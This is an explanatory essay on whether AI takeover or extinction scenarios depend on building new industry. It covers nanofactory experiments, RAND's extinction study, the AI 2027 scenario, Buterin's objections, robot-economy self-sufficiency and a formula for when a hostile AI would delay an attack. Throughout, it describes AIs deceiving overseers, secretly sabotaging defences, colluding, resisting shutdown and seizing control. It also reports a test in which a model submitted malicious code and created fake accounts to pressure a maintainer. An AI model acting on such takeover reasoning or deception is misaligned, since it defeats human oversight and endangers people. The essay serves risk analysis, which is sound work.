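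Jones replied in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that jostling would harm stiff motors and that no machine in a warm body can escape it. Diamond is very stiff in large blocks, but diamond parts a few nanometres across would be rather floppy. A sealed housing works for a computer chip because only electrical signals go in and out, but a nanorobot would have to exchange molecules with its surroundings. Jones had seen no convincing design for an opening that would admit only the right molecules.

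This last objection is much more serious for Yudkowsky's microbes than for a desktop factory. The factory could run on purified ingredients in a vacuum, while the microbes would have to collect raw materials from the open air and survive in the bloodstream. But Jones conceded that none of his objections proved such machines impossible. Similarly, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations in 2006. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such factories, and recommended experiments.

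### What titotal found in 2023

Freitas and Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. titotal looked through its publications and found only theory and simulation. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. At this scale a tool can hold atoms only by bonding to them, so titotal compares placing them to gluing a brick to your hand, gluing the brick to a wall and then tearing your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon usually came away with the tool. A version with germanium atoms at the tip failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later and more detailed simulation found that the germanium tool always worked, but titotal doubted that result.

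Only one experimental team took part, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He told titotal that the team abandoned diamond after ten months with only a few poor images of its surface. Researchers can repair a damaged microscope tip on silicon by pressing it into the surface, but on diamond the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Theorists had spent years designing tools for a surface that experimenters could barely image. The team turned to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

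Funding was also scarce. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle worked, had an income of $2,194 in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a 2015 budget of more than $1.5 billion, but nobody was running a focused effort to reach Drexler's goal. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement that the goal was feasible, while Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science was hard.

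titotal judged the research "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories would take at least another 60 years at the current rate, if they were possible at all. Earlier enthusiasts had been far too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

titotal slightly understates what experimenters had done. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM dragged xenon atoms, which barely stick to anything, across a nickel surface to spell the company's name. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues did more than this with silicon, lifting single atoms out of the surface and putting atoms back, but titotal describes their experiment as a similar feat. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues wrote letters by swapping atoms between a microscope tip and a surface. But none of these teams built anything upwards from the surface.

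### Experiments since 2025

The research continued, although it seemed to have stopped. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, was pursuing the same goal, with Freitas and Merkle among its collaborators. One of its scientists explains in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that the company had been filing patent applications instead of publishing journal articles. It posted its first experimental paper in August 2025.

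The main innovation in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of unreliable microscope tips. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. Researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, and these can change whenever the tip touches something. The inverted microscope instead moves a flat piece of silicon over a surface dotted with tall molecules. Chemists make these molecules to a known design, and each one serves as both a microscope tip and a tool. Researchers can switch to a fresh tool by moving the silicon to another molecule.

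*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) describes using this method to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. The team removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive site, then brought the tool up to it and pulled away, leaving the carbon behind. They arranged nine pairs in an X and also joined pairs into chains four atoms long. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon the same tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts. That team then designed another tool to remove silicon atoms instead.

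| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

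These results go against Smalley's strongest claim. The reactions took place in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, and the tools usually released their cargo in the right place. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics publication sympathetic to Drexler, concludes that fat and sticky fingers were design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least in these systems. But Smalley's prediction of a very short list still fits the results quite well.

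The success rates are also far too low for manufacturing. Multiplying the rates for the four carbon steps gives about a 70% chance of making the final eight-atom pattern without a mistake. At 93% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is less than one in a thousand. A million steps would place enough carbon for a cube of diamond about 22 nanometres wide, much smaller than a bacterium. For an even chance of building that cube without an error, the tools could fail only about once in 1.4 million steps. Silicon removal never failed in the recorded attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

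Correcting mistakes would relax this requirement. Blue and colleagues noticed a stray silicon atom after one operation and removed it with a second operation. But someone would have to find a correction for each kind of mistake, and checking every step takes time.

The experiments also give some evidence of how well theory can replace trials. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond that had to break was about 1% stronger than the bond that had to hold. Those figures alone suggested that the tool would usually keep its carbon, but it usually let go. A fuller simulation of the movement gave the right result. Theory was more useful for the silicon-removing tool. Blue and colleagues reasoned that replacing its germanium atom with carbon would strengthen the bond that held the cargo, and the new tool never left its carbon behind. An AI could probably make many such improvements by calculation,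 but it would still need to run tests where two outcomes are as close as they were for Cowie and colleagues.

These results are a long way from a nanofactory. The carbon experiments took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the silicon removal at up to 77 degrees above it. Each tool worked once, and chemists made it by ordinary methods. Nobody has used such tools to make another tool, let alone a machine that copies itself. The company, which hopes to sell the technology, keeps most of its data private. No outside laboratory has reported repeating the results.

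### What cells prove

A bacterium is a machine made of molecules that builds copies of itself from simple ingredients, so self-replication at this scale is clearly possible. Defenders of fast nanotechnology often start from this fact, but it doesn't prove that stiff machines could also copy themselves, or that they could outcompete living things in the natural environment.

Biology might also provide the first tools. Yudkowsky's scenario begins with self-assembling proteins, and Drexler suggested a similar route in 2003. Engineers would build soft machines that work in liquid, use them to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then build stiffer machines in stages. In interviews with Open Philanthropy, Drexler and Jones considered biological materials the more promising starting point, while Moriarty favoured microscopes. But Jones thought it completely unclear how anyone would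 get from soft machines to hard ones, although he couldn't rule it out.

titotal asks why a wobbly biological robot would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope. It probably wouldn't, but trillions of such robots could work at once, while a microscope places one fragment at a time. The Ottawa experiments used microscopes, so they don't test this route.

Another reply is that the failure of diamondoid would be little evidence against other designs. Far more materials are possible than anyone has examined, and titotal agrees that if nanofactories are possible, they probably won't be made of diamondoid. The reply is reasonable, since Yudkowsky offered his story only as an example. But supporters chose diamondoid because they had analysed it in the most detail. If it failed, confidence in the alternatives should fall at least a little, because the case for them would rest more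 on faith in superintelligence and less on engineering.

### How much could AI speed up the work?

Unless there is an intelligence explosion, titotal expects AI to help only modestly over the next decade or so. It could write code, speed up some simulations, interpret microscope images and adjust the microscope's tip. People would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. A far more capable AI would have to either work at the pace of human laboratories or wait for people to build an automated one, which would probably take more than a few years.

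The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that titotal had asked the wrong question. He agreed that ordinary human research probably wouldn't produce nanofactories within our lifetimes, but wanted to know what a million superintelligences could do in a few years with a country of obedient human helpers. In his view the helpers wouldn't have to work at a normal human pace, because the AIs would do all the thinking, and an automated laboratory might take less than a year or two. The two gave these estimates:

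| Question | titotal | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory physically possible? | 0–10% | About 80% |
| Is some self-copying machine more impressive than existing life possible, in any material? | Over 95% | 95% |
| Could a million superintelligences build something like it in a few years? | Probably not | About 50% |

Both admitted they were guessing. They almost agree about what is physically possible if any material will do, so most of their disagreement is about the number and speed of experiments. They also disagree about whether so many AIs would cooperate. Kokotajlo added that if the work took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways to take over.

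Secrecy would slow the work, as Kokotajlo accepts. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting an attempt. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed also thought a close observer was extremely unlikely to be surprised, unless a government ran a secret project. The Ottawa company gives some reason to doubt that an attempt would be noticed. Its patents were public, but titotal searched the scientific literature carefully and still called the field fairly dead less than three years before the carbon experiments.

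### Exploratory engineering

Instead of guessing, researchers could try to work out what the technology would require. Exploratory engineering uses known physics to study designs that nobody can build yet. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation for the speed a rocket gains is:

Δv = u × ln(m0/m1)

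Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m0 is the rocket's mass with fuel and m1 is its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses. Burning liquid hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the full rocket has to weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, the ratio would be about 12,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which kind of fuel to use without building anything. Similarly, Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around most of the world about 19 years before it was done.

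Epoch AI concedes it chose successful examples. Both examples also depended on a few well-understood quantities, whereas a nanofactory would depend on many reactions that nobody has tried. *Nanosystems* is exploratory engineering too, and scientists still disagree about its conclusions after more than 30 years.

Epoch AI's proposal, published in July 2026, is to combine this method with explicit assumptions about AI:

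1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. Specify how many AIs there are, how capable and fast they are, and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Researchers could then change the assumptions and see which ones matter. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the argument would depend on which extra abilities a superintelligence would need.

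Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such work, and it concerns solar power rather than nanotechnology. In it, Binder studies a simple solar power system that abundant robot labour might double in a matter of weeks. The nanotechnology literature offers little to build on. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes it as often dominated by older, speculative papers. A 2007 roadmap lists what researchers would need to achieve, but Jones points out in Foresight Institute's *what kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* that it gives little detail on how to achieve it.

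Any estimate would depend heavily on how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence, and nobody knows whether a nanofactory would need closer to 50 or 5,000. The Ottawa experiments could supply some of the data for a better estimate, such as how long chemists need to make a new tool and how often simulations correctly predict what the tool will do.

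## Which routes to AI catastrophe depend on new industry?

An attack with self-copying nanomachines would require a technology that nobody yet knows how to build. Other feared catastrophes would require only large numbers of machines that factories can already make, or weapons and power stations that already exist, or nothing more than software. The engineering objection is much stronger against some of these routes than others:

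| What the route needs | Examples | How far the engineering objection reaches |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Nanofactories | Furthest, because the experiments could take years or decades |
| Large new production | Millions of capable robots, deliberate warming of the planet | It delays the danger and makes the preparations hard to hide |
| Existing infrastructure | Nuclear arsenals, power grids, laboratories, robots already in use | Not far, because people have already done the building |
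| Software alone | Persuasion, theft, cyberattacks | Hardly at all, until the AI needs something built or repaired |

Many scenarios combine these needs. An attack with a new disease, for example, might need new science but could use existing laboratories.

How much new industry an AI catastrophe would require also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their future. They argue that human misuse, careless organisations or competition could lead to any of these, even if no AI wants to hurt anyone. Disempowerment probably requires the least new hardware, because an AI could take over existing institutions.

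### RAND's test of extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND studied the most extreme outcome in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they didn't ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. A collapse that left survivors did not count. They examined three cases:

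| Case | What they concluded | What it would need physically |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way for it to cause extinction | Existing weapons |
| Pathogens | They could not rule extinction out | Laboratories, and a way to reach isolated survivors |
| Deliberate warming | Extinction is physically possible, but it is unclear how AI would help bring it about | Hundreds of millions of tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases |

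Killing everyone is difficult because there are so many people in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, the disease would have to kill more than 99.9999%, including people who had isolated themselves to avoid it. Vermeer also expects that some people would survive the explosions, fallout and resulting cold if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads.

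The engineering objection is most useful against the third case. If a very large chemical plant made a million tonnes of gas a year, 30 such plants would take ten years to make 300 million tonnes, and an AI would have to hide that industry from international monitoring throughout. In the other two cases, it would need much less new equipment, and the main obstacles are access and the survivors.

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these means:

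1. The objective of causing it.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The fourth capability is needed because killing everyone is difficult, and an AI would have to pursue the survivors after society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND researchers thought the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. They thought someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

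These conclusions apply only to extinction. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not count as extinction by RAND's standard.

### The reply that control comes first

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the RAND researchers studied the wrong step, because an AI could take control before causing extinction. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once in control, the AI could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".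 A commenter defending the article adds that the AI could have billions of years to do so.

The Rotterdam comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the country and was threatening to bomb more cities. An AI would need an equivalent force, either robots or people willing to enforce its orders. It might get the people without any new industry by taking over a government that already has soldiers and police. But those people could refuse to obey, and an AI that depends on humans for electricity and repairs would be easier to overthrow than one that doesn't.

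If the Observatory is right, an AI would not need RAND's fourth capability at the start. It could take control while people still maintained the power stations, then have people build the machines that would replace them. Slow industry would delay this replacement but not prevent it. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence against sudden extinction with today's technology, but much weaker evidence against gradual extinction that begins with a loss of control.

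### The robot factories in "AI 2027"

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes such a sequence in detail. It has two endings, and in the one where companies and governments keep racing, people lose control years before they die:

| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2027 | An American company deploys an AI that secretly serves its predecessor's goals |
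| December 2027 | People probably have their last chance to keep control |
| 2028 | The United States and China open special economic zones for factories that AI designs and manages |
| End of 2028 | The zones produce a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs use a peace agreement to combine into one AI with neither country's interests at heart |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone |

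In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent before most of the factories exist because bottlenecks slow AI research less than they slow automation. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes between the two kinds of bottleneck. A shortage of computing power, for example, slows research, while the time it takes to build a factory slows automation. If both kinds were severe, AI and industry would improve together over decades. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think better algorithms can largely overcome the research bottlenecks, so their AI needs years of construction only after it has become much smarter than people.

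Governments waive regulations in the zones, and investors spend trillions of dollars. The AI directs human workers through smartphones and special glasses as they convert existing factories, much as carmakers did in the Second World War. The first robots help build better factories, which build better robots. The authors estimate that this economy would double in size in about a year if it were self-sufficient, and faster while it could buy what it needed from the human economy.

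One reason given for this doubling time is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak support, because the factory makes cars rather than more car factories, and other companies make the presses, robots and machine tools it needs. Binder's calculation includes those suppliers and gives a similar doubling time on much better evidence. But Binder also expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take four or five years. The zones in the scenario can grow faster at first only because they start small and draw on the rest of the economy's output.

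How hard it would be to make a million robots a month depends on what the robots can do. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, or almost three million a month, but only about 16,000 humanoids in the whole year. Humanoid output was doubling every six months. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 works out at about 4,200 humanoids a month, so reaching a million a month would take almost eight more doublings. At six months each, that would happen in early 2030, a little over a year later than in the scenario. Epoch AI warns that the trend started from a tiny base, and its analysis assumes that ordinary human managers run the expansion.

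Getting new factories to work right away is more doubtful than supplying the raw materials. A million 70-kilogram robots weigh 70,000 tonnes, and the world's carmakers produce more than 100 times that weight in vehicles every month. But the AI's designs are supposed to be "generations ahead" of existing ones, which would make many of the new factories pioneer plants. Ford was making a proven aircraft at Willow Run and still needed 40 months to get from bare ground to 428 bombers a month, while the scenario's planners have less than a year.

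If the factories took two years longer than in the scenario, the final attack would come in 2032 instead of 2030, but people would still have lost control in December 2027. The delay would change the outcome only if it gave people a chance to regain control, and in the scenario they see no reason to try because the AI seems to be making them rich.

According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time of publication, although he still considered 2027 the most likely year. In December 2025 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. The new model predates the rapid AI progress of 2026, so its dates may already be too late. Both revisions concerned software rather than how quickly factories could be built.

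### Would defences improve as well?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the scenario's last step in a July 2025 essay. He objected that the attacker gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the same scenario includes cures for most diseases. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it point by point.

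Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediately telling people they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, the average would fall to about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. But Buterin gives a range of roughly 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and at 10 each patient would still infect 1.5 people, so the outbreak would grow.

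Buterin argues that imperfect defences can still be useful, because a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking. He adds three conditions: local authorities must run their own physical security, the AI must be unable to disable every country's defences by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He also thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders, who can use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it.

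Kokotajlo accepts that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more time for defences. His main reply is that the best AIs would all be on the same side. Companies and governments that wanted better defences would ask those AIs to design them, and the AIs could do the job badly without attracting much suspicion. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argues that even rival AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains.

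Kokotajlo had worried that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would be too late to help. Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, answers that six months might not matter much if building the physical infrastructure for a takeover takes several years, which is a version of the engineering objection. On this view, slow industry helps mainly by giving a second company time to catch up. The delay does little good if every company makes the same mistakes in training its AI.

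The engineering objection also applies to the defences. Buterin reasons that if one AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, another can install filters and sensors in the world's buildings. If the factories take much longer, the filters probably will too. A disease that spreads by itself could do so before either is built, so slow construction could favour the attacker in this case.

### Software and hired people

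An AI can spread copies of itself, argue with millions of people and break into computers without building anything. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing a loss of control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These are mainly matters of software and access, so evidence about the speed of factories can't show how soon AIs will improve at them.

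AI is already strong in some of the relevant skills. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks. In their experiment with 3,160 people, this moved opinion by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Neither study tested whether an AI could talk an official into surrendering control of something important. The AI in AI 2027 doesn't need to do that, because it gains power through ordinary lobbying and good advice.

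In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test shows what it could attempt rather than what it does in normal use.

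Cyberattacks can stop machinery much more easily than they can build it. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. A much larger attack could do lasting damage if it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace. Such an attack would also threaten the AI's own electricity supply.

An AI could pay people to do physical work. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* suggests that it might get the money by hacking banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). That would pay 126,000 people $50,000 each for a year, and most of them would not need to know who employed them or why.

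Money doesn't remove the need for skill, however. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, access to the best chatbots did not measurably help novices complete a series of laboratory tasks. An AI would have to recruit experienced people, who are scarcer than novices and more likely to recognise a suspicious request. It could divide the work so that nobody saw the whole plan, but that would make mistakes harder to find.

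An AI could also take over machines already in use. RAND has warned policymakers that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In an exercise designed by RAND, an AI has taken control of robots, drones and the systems that manage water and power. An AI that seized such machines would not have to wait for new factories, but it could use them only for what they were built to do.

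### Could an AI survive without human industry?

An AI that killed or lost its human workers would have to maintain its own power supply and computers. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts and materials that an industrial system can make without outside supply. Buterin's definition of AGI, as quoted by Coinlive, is in effect a test of closure. It requires that an AI uploaded into a robot body could continue civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared.

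A 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describes a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon that would mine the soil, make parts and assemble a copy of itself in about a year. It cites earlier estimates that space factories could make 90 to 96% of what they needed. The rest, nicknamed "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include electronics, bearings and precision instruments. These estimates are only a rough guide to the seed factory, because they were for factories that did not copy themselves.

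If a factory has closure c, each tonne of imported parts is enough for this many tonnes of factory:

1/(1 − c)

At 96% closure, each copy of the 100-tonne seed factory requires four tonnes of imported parts, so imports have to grow as fast as the factories. If the number of factories doubled every year, the first year's copy would need four tonnes of imported parts and the tenth year's 512 copies would need 2,048 tonnes. If deliveries stopped, the factories could make copies only until they had used up their stock of imported parts.

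A high percentage can therefore be misleading, since the missing few per cent may be the hardest parts to make. For an AI, these would include the chips it runs on. The most advanced chips depend on ASML's machines, each of which has about 100,000 parts, and on suppliers in many countries. No country can make such chips entirely by itself today. A robot economy that made all its own steel, concrete and motors would still depend on people in Taiwan and the Netherlands if they supplied its chips.

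An AI would not have to achieve full closure immediately, because it could live off what people left behind:

| What the AI needs | What it could use at first | What it would eventually have to make |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Those in data centres, offices and homes | New chips, and the machines that make them |
| Power | Solar panels, which can last 25 years or more | New panels, batteries and electrical equipment |
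| Spare parts | Warehouses and scrap | Bearings, motors, seals and lubricants |

If 10 million AI chips survived and 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 3.5 million would still work after ten years and about 420,000 after thirty. That would give a capable AI decades to rebuild the missing industries. It could also accept slower, cruder chips made with simpler equipment, since it would have no customers demanding the best.

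Electricity is a more urgent problem. Most power stations need fuel deliveries and frequent attention, and the grid would probably fail within days or weeks without operators. A leading AI chip, with its cooling and other equipment, uses roughly as much electricity as a large rooftop solar array produces on average. A small population of AIs might keep running on scattered panels and batteries, but a one-gigawatt data centre would need around five gigawatts of panels and enough storage to run through the night.

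The AI would also need robots able to find, move and repair all this equipment before the people who do it now were gone. Today's humanoid robots are far from good enough. If the AI had only a few capable robots, they would have to repair one another and build more from scrap, and an unexpected fault could end the recovery. An AI might conceivably rebuild industry slowly from such a start, but one that aimed to survive would have good reason to prepare first.

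### Does dependence make people safe?

An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason not to kill them, which makes an early attack less attractive. While it depends on them, it also has to stay in large data centres that its owners control, so people can monitor it more easily. Researchers could use this period to find out whether it is trustworthy.

But a hostile AI that depends on human industry might just delay its attack. In AI 2027, the AI could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027 but decides against it because people might still manage to switch it off. Instead, it helps them build robots and waits until it no longer needs anyone. AI 2027 therefore accepts that AI depends on human industry, and places the attack in 2030 rather than 2027 for that reason.

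A simple calculation shows how both arguments can be right. Let p be the chance that an attack would succeed now, r the chance that it would succeed once the AI was self-sufficient, and q the chance that people would neither discover its intentions nor replace it in the meantime. Waiting gives the AI a better chance of success if:

q × r > p

| Chance of success now (p) | Chance of success later (r) | The AI should wait if its chance of staying in place (q) is above |
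|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 30% | 95% | 32% |
| 80% | 95% | 84% |

In the first row, the AI depends heavily on people, so it should wait even if they have a 90% chance of catching it. The delay gives people an excellent opportunity to catch it if they look. If they don't look, q is close to 100% and they gain only time. The opposite danger is that an AI that expects its developers to replace it within weeks may act early, even with a small chance of success, because it has little to lose.

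This reasoning applies only to an AI that plans ahead and wants to survive. An AI's need for electricity would not deter a terrorist who used the AI to design a weapon, or an AI that pursued a short-term goal without considering the consequences.

Good behaviour during this period would also be hard to interpret. A trustworthy AI and a patient hostile one would both keep the factories running and follow instructions, so an uneventful year would be only weak evidence that the AI was trustworthy. Researchers would need other evidence, such as results from tests the AI couldn't recognise as tests or from methods for examining its internal reasoning.

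Governments could try to prolong AI's dependence on people by keeping people in charge of something essential to a robot economy, such as advanced chip factories. This would slow their economic growth somewhat, and each government would worry that a rival might automate its factories first. An AI trying to become independent could also undermine the arrangement by offering to make the chips more cheaply.
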